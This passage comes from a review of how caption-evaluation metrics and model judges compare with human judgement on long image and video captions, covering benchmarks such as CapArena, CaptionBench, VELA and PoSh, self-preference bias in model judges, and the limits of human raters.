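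The judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other both fell by 17 to 19 points from the easiest level to the hardest, which suggests that much of the judge's decline reflects pairs on which people also disagree. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between people to different views about which parts of an image matter. They conclude that the judge still falls short of people on the two hardest levels. This is probably right, but each human figure comes from only 100 pairs and has a margin of error of about 8 to 10 points.

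VDC-Score fell further, from 69 to 46 per cent. It ranks systems well mainly because most pairs of models are not close in quality, and a metric can order those pairs correctly without distinguishing between two equally good descriptions.

### Finding errors in video captions

CapArena's models date from 2024. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on captions from six newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Their benchmark, CaptionBench, has 196 video clips with a median length of ten seconds. Each model wrote a one-paragraph overview of every clip, typically 64 to 95 words. Annotators accepted each overview as written or corrected its errors, and a second person checked their work. The annotators accepted 752 overviews and rejected 392.

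The team scored each overview against the other models' approved overviews of the same clip, using the corrected version where annotators had rejected the original. The AUC is the chance that an accepted overview scores higher than a rejected one.

| Score | AUC | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.510 | 0.473 to 0.546 |
| CIDEr-style score | 0.528 | 0.488 to 0.567 |
| Length (shorter is better) | 0.524 | 0.486 to 0.562 |
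| Gemini 3.1 Pro watching the video (fewer errors is better) | 0.558 | 0.519 to 0.597 |

Only the model judge did measurably better than guessing, and the margin was small. Some of the captions it judged came from the same model, and it found the fewest errors in those. Using only corrected overviews as references didn't improve BLEU-4, which then had an AUC of 0.479.

This is partly because the test is very strict. An annotator could reject an 85-word overview for one wrong statement, and more than a third of the corrections changed fewer than six words. In one clip, small dark objects rolled towards the background, but the caption described them as rolling towards the foreground. Changing that one word reverses the meaning but hardly affects the number of shared n-grams in the paragraph.

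These results are therefore good evidence that word overlap can't identify errors in mostly accurate captions, but weaker evidence about how well it ranks models. Average BLEU-4 had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the share of overviews that annotators accepted, which could easily be chance with six models. BLEU-4 ranked Qwen3.8-27B third, while people ranked it last. Some of this difference arose because the references included captions from a closely related model. With references from three unrelated models, Qwen3.8-27B ranked fourth.

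The authors work for Deccan AI, a data-annotation company with a commercial interest in showing that human correction finds what metrics miss. They tested only BLEU-4, a version of CIDEr without its length penalty, and one judge, leaving out CLIPScore, learned metrics and metrics designed for long text. The references are corrected machine captions rather than independent human descriptions, and a typical correction kept 93.5 per cent of the machine's words. No second annotator judged the captions independently, so nobody knows how high an AUC a person would achieve.

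### The case that learned metrics still work

Sarto and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion in their survey. They asked six vision-language models for short and longer captions of COCO images, then scored the captions against COCO's usual short references. Some of the results are shown below, with a human baseline obtained by scoring one COCO caption against the others.

| Source | Words | CIDEr | CLIPScore | PAC-S++ | Polos |
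|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, short | 10.2 | 142.2 | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| InstructBLIP, long | 43.3 | 2.8 | 0.828 | 0.738 | 0.709 |
| LLaVA-1.5, short | 14.5 | 69.6 | 0.785 | 0.707 | 0.666 |
| LLaVA-1.5, long | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.813 | 0.722 | 0.689 |
| IDEFICS-3, short | 14.2 | 62.2 | 0.801 | 0.710 | 0.615 |
| IDEFICS-3, long | 123.6 | 8.3 | 0.777 | 0.697 | 0.605 |
| Human captions | 10.4 | 87.6 | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.654 |

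PAC-S++ works like CLIPScore but uses a version of CLIP trained further on cleaner captions. PAC-S++ and the other learned metrics changed little as captions got longer, while CIDEr fell sharply. The survey concludes that recent learned metrics remain reliable for longer captions, and that metrics that don't use reference captions are generally preferable.

CIDEr's collapse doesn't show whether the long captions were good. CIDEr-D's length penalty cuts the score of a 50-word caption to less than a billionth when the reference has ten words, however accurate the caption is. Long references don't solve this, because the penalty still cuts a 150-word caption's score to about four millionths against a 120-word reference. CIDEr-D scores for long captions therefore depend heavily on whether the caption and reference happen to be about the same length.

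But the steadiness of the other scores doesn't establish that they are valid, since a metric that gave every caption 0.8 would also be steady. The survey has no human ratings of these long captions, so it can't show whether better captions scored higher. CapArena does have human judgements. On its captions, CLIPScore ranked the models in roughly the reverse of the human order, and Polos matched the human judgements less well than caption length did.

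Caption length may also explain some of the difference between the two sources. Even the long captions from five of the survey's six models averaged under 50 words, so CLIPScore may work reasonably well at that length and still fail on captions of 100 words or more.

Training a learned metric on human ratings doesn't seem to guarantee that it will score human captions fairly. In the survey, Polos gave COCO's human captions 0.654, well below the 0.708 it gave VinVL's, even though THumB's raters had judged VinVL's captions worse than good human ones. However, the survey didn't remove careless human captions, as the THumB team had.

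### VELA

Some newer metrics were designed for captions of 100 words or more. *VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) introduced one trained on ratings of long captions. A small language model processes the candidate caption and the references, and a version of CLIP adapted to longer text compares the candidate with the image. A final layer combines the results into three scores: descriptiveness (how much detail the caption includes), relevance (whether the details are correct) and fluency. Because the language model doesn't generate text, scoring a caption takes about a quarter of a second, compared with nearly two seconds for GPT-4o.

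The team also built LongCap-Arena, a dataset to train and test the metric. The dataset has 7,805 images with human-written descriptions averaging 131 words, and 32,246 ratings of captions from ten models. The table gives tau times 100 on the two test sets.

| Metric | Descriptiveness | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| VELA | 56.4 and 54.0 | 40.0 and 52.3 | 57.4 and 39.0 |
| GPT-4o, no references | 54.1 and 43.6 | 36.8 and 37.3 | 20.9 and 25.2 |
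| GPT-4o, with references | 47.0 and 46.9 | 26.2 and 30.4 | 35.4 and 25.1 |
| Polos | 28.5 and 41.1 | 18.1 and 22.4 | 30.6 and 20.0 |
| CLIPScore | 24.5 and 27.3 | 18.6 and 22.5 | 25.5 and 24.5 |
| BLEU | 28.6 and 32.0 | 2.4 and −10.1 | 25.5 and −3.5 |
| CIDEr | −7.0 and 4.0 | 6.7 and −3.4 | 4.4 and 1.9 |
| One person | 56.1 and 48.9 | 46.6 and 52.6 | 24.5 and 24.4 |

BLEU scores agree somewhat with human judgments of how detailed a caption is, but almost not at all with judgments of whether the details are correct. VELA does well on both, and Matsuda and colleagues call its performance superhuman because it beats one person on descriptiveness and fluency.

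This claim needs care because the standard is an average of at least three people's ratings, and one person's rating naturally varies around such an average. VELA's training also included ratings of captions from the same ten models. It could have learned, for example, that one model tends to repeat itself, which would raise its fluency correlation without making it a better judge of unfamiliar writing. None of the scored captions came from people, and some came from older systems such as BLIP-2, so the test can't show how VELA would score a good human description or the output of a much stronger model.

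### PoSh

*PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) is closer to SPICE. It breaks the candidate and a reference into objects, attributes and relationships, keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how clearly each element of one text appears in the other. Candidate elements missing from the reference count as mistakes, and reference elements missing from the candidate count as omissions. Because each score comes from particular phrases, a developer can see what lowered it.

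Tracking who has which attribute matters in long captions. One caption of a painting put the man pouring water in the centre, though he is at the right, and wrongly called all three figures nude. BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE all still scored it above a more accurate caption.

The team tested PoSh on CapArena and on a new dataset, DOCENT, which pairs artworks from the US National Gallery of Art with expert descriptions averaging 251 words. Art history students made 600 comparisons between descriptions from four models. The table includes LLaVA-Critic, a vision-language model trained as a judge. It also includes GPT-4o scoring captions one at a time, which worked less well on CapArena than comparing two directly.

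| Metric | DOCENT, same choice as people | CapArena, same choice as people | CapArena, Spearman for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoSh | 70.7% | 59.2% | 0.931 |
| GPT-4o, with image and reference | 67.3% | 55.4% | 0.890 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 66.8% | 64.0% | 0.987 |
| SPICE | 58.5% | 41.7% | 0.275 |
| CLIPScore | 53.5% | 32.5% | −0.574 |
| METEOR | 44.8% | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| Caption length | 38.0% | 58.7% | 0.710 |

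PoSh's lead on DOCENT is small relative to the margin of error, which is about 4 points. On CapArena, PoSh agreed with people's choices about as often as caption length did but ranked the models much better, so its errors must have been less biased toward particular models.

CapArena and DOCENT give opposite results for the older metrics. Choosing the longer caption worked on CapArena but matched people's choices only 38 per cent of the time on DOCENT. METEOR's agreement with people also fell on DOCENT, while agreement for SPICE and CLIPScore rose by 17 and 21 points. A researcher who validated METEOR on CapArena and then used it for descriptions of art would often pick the worse caption.

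DOCENT's judges could see the expert description and rated overall quality by which caption was the better substitute for it. That favours reference-based metrics such as PoSh, just as the original test of CIDEr favoured similarity to human captions. The models were also far from matching the experts, since even the best of them, GPT-4o, covered only half of the content in the expert descriptions. DOCENT therefore tests metrics on long captions, but not on captions that rival human ones.

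PoSh also served as a reward for training a captioner. In a small human comparison of 40 pairs, this captioner left out fewer details than a model trained to imitate expert descriptions, but it made more mistakes. The annotators slightly preferred its captions overall, though they agreed with each other only weakly.

### Text that the metric never reads

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 60 words of English. The human descriptions in DOCCI average 122 words, so CLIPScore would evaluate only about the first half of a caption that long. Invented objects or important details in the second half would not affect the score.

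While choosing captioning models for a dataset of 104 million images, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (*MONET*, 2026) found that ordinary CLIP scores correlated poorly with people's votes on long captions. Scores from LongCLIP, a version that accepts longer text, correlated better with the votes.

Truncation is only part of the problem. On CapArena, switching from CLIP to LongCLIP improved the correlation with the human ranking from −0.574 to −0.226, which is still no better than chance. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such models can't reliably match the fine details of a long description to an image. In VELA, replacing the long-text version of CLIP with the ordinary one lowered tau for descriptiveness by 1.5 points on one test set and 4 on the other.

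Another remedy is to score each sentence separately and average the results. In Matsuda and colleagues' tests, this lowered CLIPScore's tau for descriptiveness from 24.5 to −8.6 on one test set and from 27.3 to 12.8 on the other. Averaging does not reward a caption for saying more. If a caption's main sentence scores 0.80 and two accurate sentences about the background score 0.70 and 0.60, the average is 0.70, so deleting both background sentences would raise the score to 0.80.

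### When the reference is the poorer description

A metric that compared GPT-4o's description of the yacht only with the human description would give no credit for the posters, or even count them as a mistake, as with the rainbow in the fire hydrant picture.

Suppose a candidate caption has 40 elements, of which 30 are in the reference, six are true but missing from it, and four are false. The caption is 90 per cent accurate, but a metric that checks it only against the reference would score it at 75 per cent. A vaguer caption with 20 elements, 17 of them in the reference and three false, is 85 per cent accurate and would score 85 per cent, so the metric would rank it higher even though it is less accurate and less detailed.

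Ananthram and colleagues found that PoSh sometimes made errors because a caption included correct details that the reference lacked. Matsuda and colleagues examined 25 cases where VELA's score was far from the human rating and traced 12 to references that lacked detail or accuracy. Giving GPT-4o references also lowered its tau for relevance on both LongCap-Arena test sets, from 36.8 to 26.2 and from 37.3 to 30.4. These drops are consistent with GPT-4o sometimes treating a true detail as false because the reference didn't mention it.

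Audio captioning has the same problem. In *SonicCaps* (2026), listeners preferred machine captions to human ones. When machine captions are better than the references, a metric that measures similarity to the references gives higher scores to systems that imitate the weaker text.

Without references, however, VELA's tau for descriptiveness fell from 56.4 to 54.3 on one test set and from 54.0 to 46.4 on the other. On CapArena, references made almost no difference to the GPT-4o judge. References seem to help most when they contain much more information than the captions being scored, as the expert descriptions in DOCENT do. That may be why PoSh, which never uses the image, did better than LLaVA-Critic on DOCENT but worse on CapArena, where the best captions were as good as the references.

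## Are model judges more reliable near human quality?

In CapArena, the GPT-4o judge agreed with people's choices more often than older metrics did, but less often than people agreed with each other. Model judges also do well in tests on short captions, but most of those captions came from systems well below human quality. Unlike n-gram metrics, a model judge can itself write captions, so it may favour text like its own or accept a mistake because it would have made the same one.

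### Judges lead a ranking of 33 metrics

Zhang and colleagues re-ranked 33 metrics after finding that training and test data for learned metrics overlap. For example, the Spica training set, which Pearl's developers used, contains 68 per cent of the ratings in the Polaris test set. Trained on all of Spica, Pearl ranked first on Polaris with a tau of 61.3. When the team retrained it without the duplicates, its tau fell to 57.6 and it ranked 12th.

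Judges with no training on caption ratings can't benefit from these duplicates. The team tested three small open models as judges (Qwen3-VL in two sizes and InternVL3.5-8B), with and without reference captions. The table gives tau times 100 for the best judge and some competitors. The linear model is a weighted sum of features from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, with weights fitted to human ratings.

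| Metric | Polaris | Spica | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B judge, with references | 60.5 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Linear model | 59.5 | 61.8 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| Polos | 58.9 | 60.6 | 52.6 | 54.7 | 58.8 |
| Pearl | 57.6 | 61.0 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

When given references, the three judges ranked in the top three on Polaris, Spica and Nebula. Their lead was statistically significant on Polaris and Spica, but on Nebula the top seven metrics were too close to separate.

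The judges did less well on Flickr8k-Expert, where InternVL3.5-8B ranked 17th. It was weaker at detecting captions that belonged to a different image, but it ranked fourth once the team excluded the lowest-rated captions. Changing how the team read the rating from the model's output also moved its tau on this dataset by 2.4 to 3 points, more than the gap between most of the judges.

### Why a judge can beat a human rating

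When the lowest-rated captions were excluded, the three judges given reference captions also predicted one person's rating better than the average of the caption's other ratings did. Their tau was about 2 points higher on Polaris and 3 to 4 points higher on Spica.

A metric can predict ratings better than this average does, because a few people's ratings are a noisy estimate of what people in general think. Suppose the random differences between raters are 1.5 times as large as the real differences between captions. An average of three ratings then has a correlation of 0.76 with the general opinion. A metric with a correlation of 0.80 would predict the next person's rating better, but would still be well short of a perfect 1.

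On Flickr8k-Expert, no metric was significantly better than the average of the other ratings. Zhang and colleagues also note that these datasets can't show whether judges favour text from similar models.

### Twelve models score one another's captions

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested for such favouritism directly. Twelve vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human references and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

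The team averaged the scores for each combination of captioner and judge. These averages don't show favouritism by themselves, because some judges are stricter than others and some captioners are better. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.82 and Molmo only 0.49. The team therefore standardised the averages in two steps:

1. For each judge, subtract the mean of its 12 averages and divide by their standard deviation. This removes differences in how strict judges are and how widely they spread their scores.
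2. For each captioner, do the same with the 12 adjusted scores that its captions received. This removes differences in how good the judges as a group consider each captioner.

All 12 models rated their own captions above the group's average, both with and without references. If each model were equally likely to rate its own captions above or below that average, all 12 would rate them above it only once in 4,096 times. Without references, they rated their own captions an average of 1.46 standard deviations above the group's average, ranging from 0.86 for Molmo to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B.

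Some related models also favoured each other. Four of the models use Qwen language models, and nine of the 12 scores they gave one another were above the group's average. That was the second-highest count among all 495 groups of four models, but nine or more out of 12 would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time in a single group. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, by 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations. Developers had built both using LLaVA-1.5's training data or components, and Koyama and colleagues suggest that this explains the higher scores.

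### Does the method separate favouritism from quality?

If every judge rates one captioner's captions equally far above average, the second step of the standardisation removes that advantage.

However, it doesn't show how large the favouritism is. Suppose that after the first step, 11 judges give a captioner the same score and its own model scores it 0.01 higher. The second step turns this gap into √11, or 3.32, the highest possible result with 12 judges. A gap of 1.00 would also become 3.32. InternVL2.5-8B's result of 3.03 therefore shows that it stood out from the other judges, but the gap could be small.

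The result also depends on which other judges are in the group. With references, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's result for its own captions was 0.49, partly because LLaVA-1.5 gave those captions an unusually low score. Without LLaVA-1.5, the result rose to 0.93.

A more basic problem is that nobody collected human ratings of these captions, so quality here means the average score from the 12 models. If Gemini correctly described a small detail that the other models couldn't detect, and scored its caption highly for it, the method would count this as favouritism. It would also miss any bias that all 12 models share, such as one towards machine-like wording.

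The study is therefore good evidence that models rate their own captions higher than other models rate them. It can't show how much of the difference is unjustified, or whether the difference is large enough to change which captioner ranks first.

### Averaging several judges

Koyama and colleagues' remedy, Pomms, is a weighted average of several judges. They added judges one at a time and set the weights using Nebula's human ratings. The table shows Kendall's tau-b (times 100) and a favouritism score based on the same standardisation.

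| Judge | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| InternVL2.5-8B alone | 54.1 | 54.6 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
| Adding Eagle2-9B | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| Adding LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 56.6 | 60.6 | −0.19 |
| Adding DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |

The five-judge version's favouritism scores for the 12 captioners were between −0.90 and 0.67, much closer to zero than most models' scores for their own captions. But part of this improvement arises because favouritism is measured as departure from the average judge, so an average of several judges will show less of it.

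Agreement with people is a more independent test, and it improved much less. Compared with GPT-4o alone, the five-judge version gained 0.3 points on Nebula and lost 2.5 on Flickr8k-Expert. The three-judge version improved on both, by 0.5 and 1.2 points. A small panel may therefore be better than a large one, although neither dataset tests captions near human quality.

### Do models prefer machine text to human text?

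Koyama and colleagues compared only machine captions. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in *AI-AI Bias* that models prefer machine text in general. They asked models to choose between two products or two scientific papers, one described by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but both descriptions were of the same item. The table shows how often people and eight models chose the item with the machine-written description.

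| Machine-written text | People | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 product descriptions | 29% of 322 choices | 52–79% |
| GPT-4 product descriptions | 28% of 214 choices | 53–95% |
| GPT-3.5 abstracts | 46% of 249 choices | 50–67% |
| GPT-4 abstracts | 60% of 279 choices | 52–82% |

The only control for quality was the choices of a small group of research assistants, who could also state no preference. Laurito and colleagues describe this baseline as preliminary. The assistants mostly preferred the human text for products, so better writing is an unlikely explanation for the models' preference there. But like the models, they leaned towards the machine text for GPT-4's abstracts, which may simply have been better.

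*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used data from a later version of the study to separate models' general preference for machine text from their preference for their own. Five models wrote the machine descriptions and then chose between machine and human text in 21,828 valid trials. Żatuchin compared how often models chose their own text over human text with how often they chose another model's text over human text. Because every model judged every other model's text, differences in writing quality and in judges' general liking for machine text cancel out. Unlike Koyama and colleagues' method, this keeps the difference in its original units.

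The models showed no clear preference for their own text, choosing it 1.9 percentage points more often, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6. This doesn't contradict Koyama and colleagues, whose method can detect even a small difference if the other judges agree closely enough. All five models shared a far larger preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them over human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people. A shared bias is harder to fix because averaging the judges won't remove it.

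However, these were promotional texts with no image to check them against, and the study's models are now old. More recent evidence on captions suggests the opposite. Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026), in *Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias*, gave people and eight models the same pairs of human and machine captions. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the machine captions and was told to match the human caption's word count exactly, which prevented a preference for longer text from affecting the result.

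The table covers pictures without people. It separates pairs where neither caption mentions a person from pairs where only the machine caption does. The human results come from 1,321 choices.

| Judge | Chose machine caption when neither mentions a person | Chose machine caption when only it mentions a person |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34.5% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, which wrote the machine captions | 57.7% | 23.5% |
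| MiniCPM-V-4.7-35B | 37.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.6% | 8.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.7-1B | 29.7% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25.9% | 1.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.2% | 0.6% |

When neither caption mentioned a person, only Qwen3-VL-8B chose the machine captions more than half the time. The other seven models mostly chose the human captions, as people did. This is evidence against a general preference for machine captions, but it fits Koyama and colleagues' finding that models favour their own captions. The two other Qwen models didn't share Qwen3-VL-8B's preference, so there is no sign here that models favour captions from their own family.

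The models judged each pair in both orders, and the table counts only pairs where they made the same choice both times. Order can matter a lot. In another part of the study, Qwen3-VL-8B compared its usual caption with one it had rewritten to leave out people. It chose the rewritten caption 85 per cent of the time when that caption came second, but 57 per cent when it came first. Counting the excluded pairs as ties would move the models' figures for captions without people by less than five points, which wouldn't change the overall pattern.

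These results are limited, though, because only one model wrote the machine captions, and the strict word count may have made them worse. The human captions were also atypical, since Madinei and colleagues chose the one most similar to what other people had written about the image. People preferred the human captions by a wide margin, so this study doesn't show how model judges would behave if the machine captions were equally good.

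### When judge and captioner make the same mistakes

Favouritism may come from shared errors as well as shared preferences. A judge checks a caption against its own reading of the image, so if the captioner misread the image in the same way, the judge will accept the mistake.

In one example from Koyama and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored this caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it a perfect score. In another example, DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun and gave its own caption 0.94 out of 1. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often judges miss such errors.

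An earlier paper, *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022), shows that a caption can be useful to a model but not to people. It tested whether people and a retrieval program could use a caption to pick out one of ten similar frames from the same video. The program used CLIP to match captions to images, and the machine captions came from ClipCap, which also uses CLIP to process images. The table shows how often people and the program picked the right frame in 1,044 sets, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

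| Who picks the frame | Human captions | Machine captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP retrieval program | 16.3% | 50.0% |

The 50 per cent figure is by design, because the researchers chose equal numbers of sets where the program had succeeded and failed with machine captions. Across all 1,872 sets, the program's accuracy was 27.9 per cent with machine captions and 17.4 per cent with human ones.

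The human captions were about twice as long as the machine captions, and their writers had seen all ten frames and often focused on tiny differences that CLIP may not handle well. This mismatch doesn't explain why the machine captions helped the program but hardly helped people. One likely reason is that ClipCap's captions reflect how CLIP represents the image, including CLIP's mistakes. Dessì and colleagues tested only this pair of systems and don't know which cues the program used.

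A model judge can rank captioners wrongly if it shares one captioner's errors. Suppose captioners X and Y each make mistakes in 20 of 100 captions. A judge that tends to misread the same images as X might detect 16 of Y's mistakes but only 8 of X's, so X would appear to make half as many mistakes as Y.

The problem probably grows as captions improve. If developers use a judge to find and remove mistakes, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones the judge can't detect. Training a captioner on a judge's scores would have the same effect. This could be one reason Gemini 3.1 Pro did barely better than guessing at identifying flawed captions in CaptionBench, though the test's very strict standard is another.

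However, model judges do penalise some of the mistakes that models make. Madinei and colleagues found that 22 open models mentioned a person in 48.8 per cent of their captions for pictures without people, compared with 12.5 per cent of human captions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon did so in more than half of theirs. All eight models that acted as judges chose the machine caption less often when it mentioned a person and the human caption didn't, and in most cases the drop was larger than for human judges.

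This may be because the mistake usually comes from stock phrasing rather than from misreading the image. Captioning models often describe a table set with food as "someone" preparing a meal, without mistaking any object for a person. A judge that interprets the scene correctly can reject that wording, but it can't correct a misreading it shares with the captioning model.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three of the five judges in Pomms use versions of the same image encoder, SigLIP, so they may share some of its errors. Judges from one company may also evaluate captions in similar ways. In *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns*, Abdoli, Cilibrasi and Al-Shikh (2025) asked models to write questions for checking 762 image descriptions. Three GPT models wrote similar questions, while Gemini's were markedly different.

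Human references give a judge information about the image that doesn't come from a model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding them raised InternVL3.5-8B's tau on Polaris from 58.6 to 60.5. But references don't reliably reduce a judge's bias toward its own captions. In Koyama and colleagues' study, adding references lowered GPT-4o's score for this bias from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64.

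## Can human judgement still serve as the standard?

The tests described so far treat people's ratings as correct. That was safe when many captions named the wrong animal or belonged to another picture. It is less safe when both captions being compared are good, because people then often disagree about which is better, and a metric that differs from one person's choice may not be wrong.

### More votes only fix random mistakes

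In CapArena, two people made the same choice on 62 per cent of the closest pairs. Suppose, ignoring ties, that one caption in each pair really is better, and that each person picks it with probability q, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.62

which gives q = 0.745. Even a perfect metric would then match one person's choice on only about 75 per cent of these pairs. But a majority of three people would pick the better caption 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 89 per cent, so collecting more votes would give a fairly reliable standard.

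Taking a majority vote only works if raters' mistakes are independent. A mistake that most raters share, like a metric's bias, remains however many votes are collected. And if raters want different things from a caption, the majority vote only shows which preference was more common in that group.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, found that untrained readers mostly pay attention to the wrong things. They asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to each read five stories, news articles or recipes and say whether a person or a model had written each one. The workers were right 57.9 per cent of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9 per cent with GPT-3, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With GPT-3, their agreement with each other was close to zero, yet they called about half of their answers definite.

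In a sample of 150 explanations, readers commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on content. Some cited the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions. Brief training helped little. The best method, three practice examples with explanations, raised accuracy to 55 per cent.

These readers were guessing who wrote a text, which is a different task from choosing the better one, and they had no image to check it against. But their habits would also be a problem in rating captions. Modern captions are usually fluent, so a rater who mostly checks the wording will miss the more important mistakes about what the image shows.

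### Crowdworkers and experts

Kasai and colleagues compared crowdworkers' scores for Chinese-to-English translations and news summaries with those of experts who followed a rubric. They shuffled texts on which the two groups strongly disagreed and asked another person to call each one good or bad. This person called 22 of the 25 summaries that the experts had rated much higher good, and none of the 25 that the crowdworkers had rated much higher. The translation check also favoured the experts.

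The crowdworkers made some of the same mistakes as n-gram metrics. They marked down a valid translation because its structure differed from the reference's, and they gave high scores to fluent but inaccurate text.

The check used only one extra judge per task, and the judge for summaries was the paper's first author. It covered only the sharpest disagreements and included no captions. Kasai and colleagues also cite a larger study by Freitag and colleagues (2021), in which professional translators using a rubric ranked translation systems very differently from crowdworkers. The choice of raters can therefore change which system appears best, and so which metric appears to agree with people. THumB's detailed rubric was meant to avoid this problem for captions.

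### Scores, choices and corrections

Even trained raters can find it hard to score good captions, so in CapArena, Cheng and colleagues replaced 1-to-5 scores with choices between two captions.

Differences in strictness between raters make this worse. Suppose a lenient rater would give captions A and B scores of 5 and 4, and a strict rater would give them 4 and 3. Both prefer A, but if the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, the captions tie at 4. Asking each rater to choose between A and B removes this problem.

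A choice between two captions records less information, though. It doesn't show whether both are poor, how far apart they are, or why one won. The choice also depends on what the annotator counts as better. In one CapArena example, GPT-4o described the figure in a mural as a possible deity or spiritual figure, while another model described it as "a woman". The annotator preferred GPT-4o's description because it was more informative. CaptionBench's rules treat an identity that the footage doesn't support as an error, so an annotator following them might have marked that description down.

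One compromise is to ask annotators to compare the same pair of descriptions on several criteria. For DOCENT, Ananthram and colleagues asked for separate comparisons of mistakes, missing details and overall quality. The judgements on mistakes and missing details help explain the overall one.

Human judgements record the most detail when annotators correct a caption and label each error. In CaptionBench, annotators accepted 72.7 per cent of the overviews from Qwen3.8-Max and 72.1 per cent of those from Muse Spark 1.2, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was wider in the timelines, which the models wrote as a series of short descriptions of successive parts of the clip. At least one part needed an almost complete rewrite in 5.8 per cent of Qwen3.8-Max's captions and 16.3 per cent of Muse Spark's. The size of a correction is only a rough guide to how serious an error is, since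 changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

### Reading the whole or the parts

The same CaptionBench annotators judged each model's overview as a whole and its timeline in separate parts, called windows. The table shows the share of the 1,144 captions in which they recorded each type of error. A camera error usually means the model mistook the camera's movement for movement in the scene.

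| Type of error | Reading the overview | Reading window by window | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or shot | 2.7% | 12.8% | 4.7 |
| Order or timing | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.8 |
| Unsupported inference | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.1 |
| Important omission | 11.5% | 17.9% | 1.6 |
| Factual error | 23.3% | 33.9% | 1.5 |

Khedia and colleagues offer two explanations. The timeline has a separate camera field, so models had to make claims there that they could leave out of the overview, and annotators can't mark a missing claim as wrong. Annotators reading a whole paragraph may also accept an error that doesn't change their general impression. They think the first explanation accounts for the especially large rise in camera errors and the second for the rise in every type. Asking a direct question about the camera in the overview would help separate the two explanations.

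The timeline's length could also explain much of the general rise. The models wrote the timeline separately from the overview, and it was more than twice as long, so it had more room for mistakes. The result therefore doesn't show that annotators missed nearly four-fifths of the camera errors in the overviews. Still, approval of a summary is weak evidence about a model's more detailed output, since 35 per cent of the captions whose overview an annotator accepted had at least one window that the same annotator rejected.

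The study does not measure agreement between annotators. A second person checked each annotation and changed only 20 of 1,143 overview verdicts, but could see the first person's work.

Two people working separately seem likely to disagree often. After allowing for chance, rejection rates had a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points across annotators and 7.1 across models. The annotator therefore seems to have affected the rejection rate about as much as the model did, though some of the variation arose because annotators saw different mixes of clips and models.

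### What blind readers need

What a caption should include depends on its reader and setting, so people can't settle it by reading carefully. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a park photograph with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in front. A description of the gazebo suits an encyclopedia article about gazebos but is little help in one about sculpture.

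In one study, 16 blind and low-vision people rated 68 image descriptions, each placed in a Wikipedia article. How easily the person could imagine the image (a coefficient of 0.42) and how relevant the details were to the article (0.44) predicted the overall ratings about equally well. Ratings from 59 sighted people correlated with those of the blind and low-vision group on every question, so sighted raters can be a useful substitute.

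Blind and low-vision participants tended to rate longer descriptions higher, while sighted participants did not. CapArena's annotators, who had no visual impairments, followed a rule that may go against this preference, under which a noticeably overlong description should lose to one of similar quality. But the Wikipedia descriptions averaged only about 25 words, so the preference for length may not extend to the long paragraphs in CapArena.

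In *ContextRef*, Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues tested whether reference-free metrics take into account the article an image appears in. Sighted crowdworkers rated 204 Wikipedia image descriptions in context, before and after seeing the image. Most metrics correlated with the ratings given after seeing the image at around 0.4, which seems respectable. The team then paired images and descriptions with the wrong articles, which should lower the metrics' scores.

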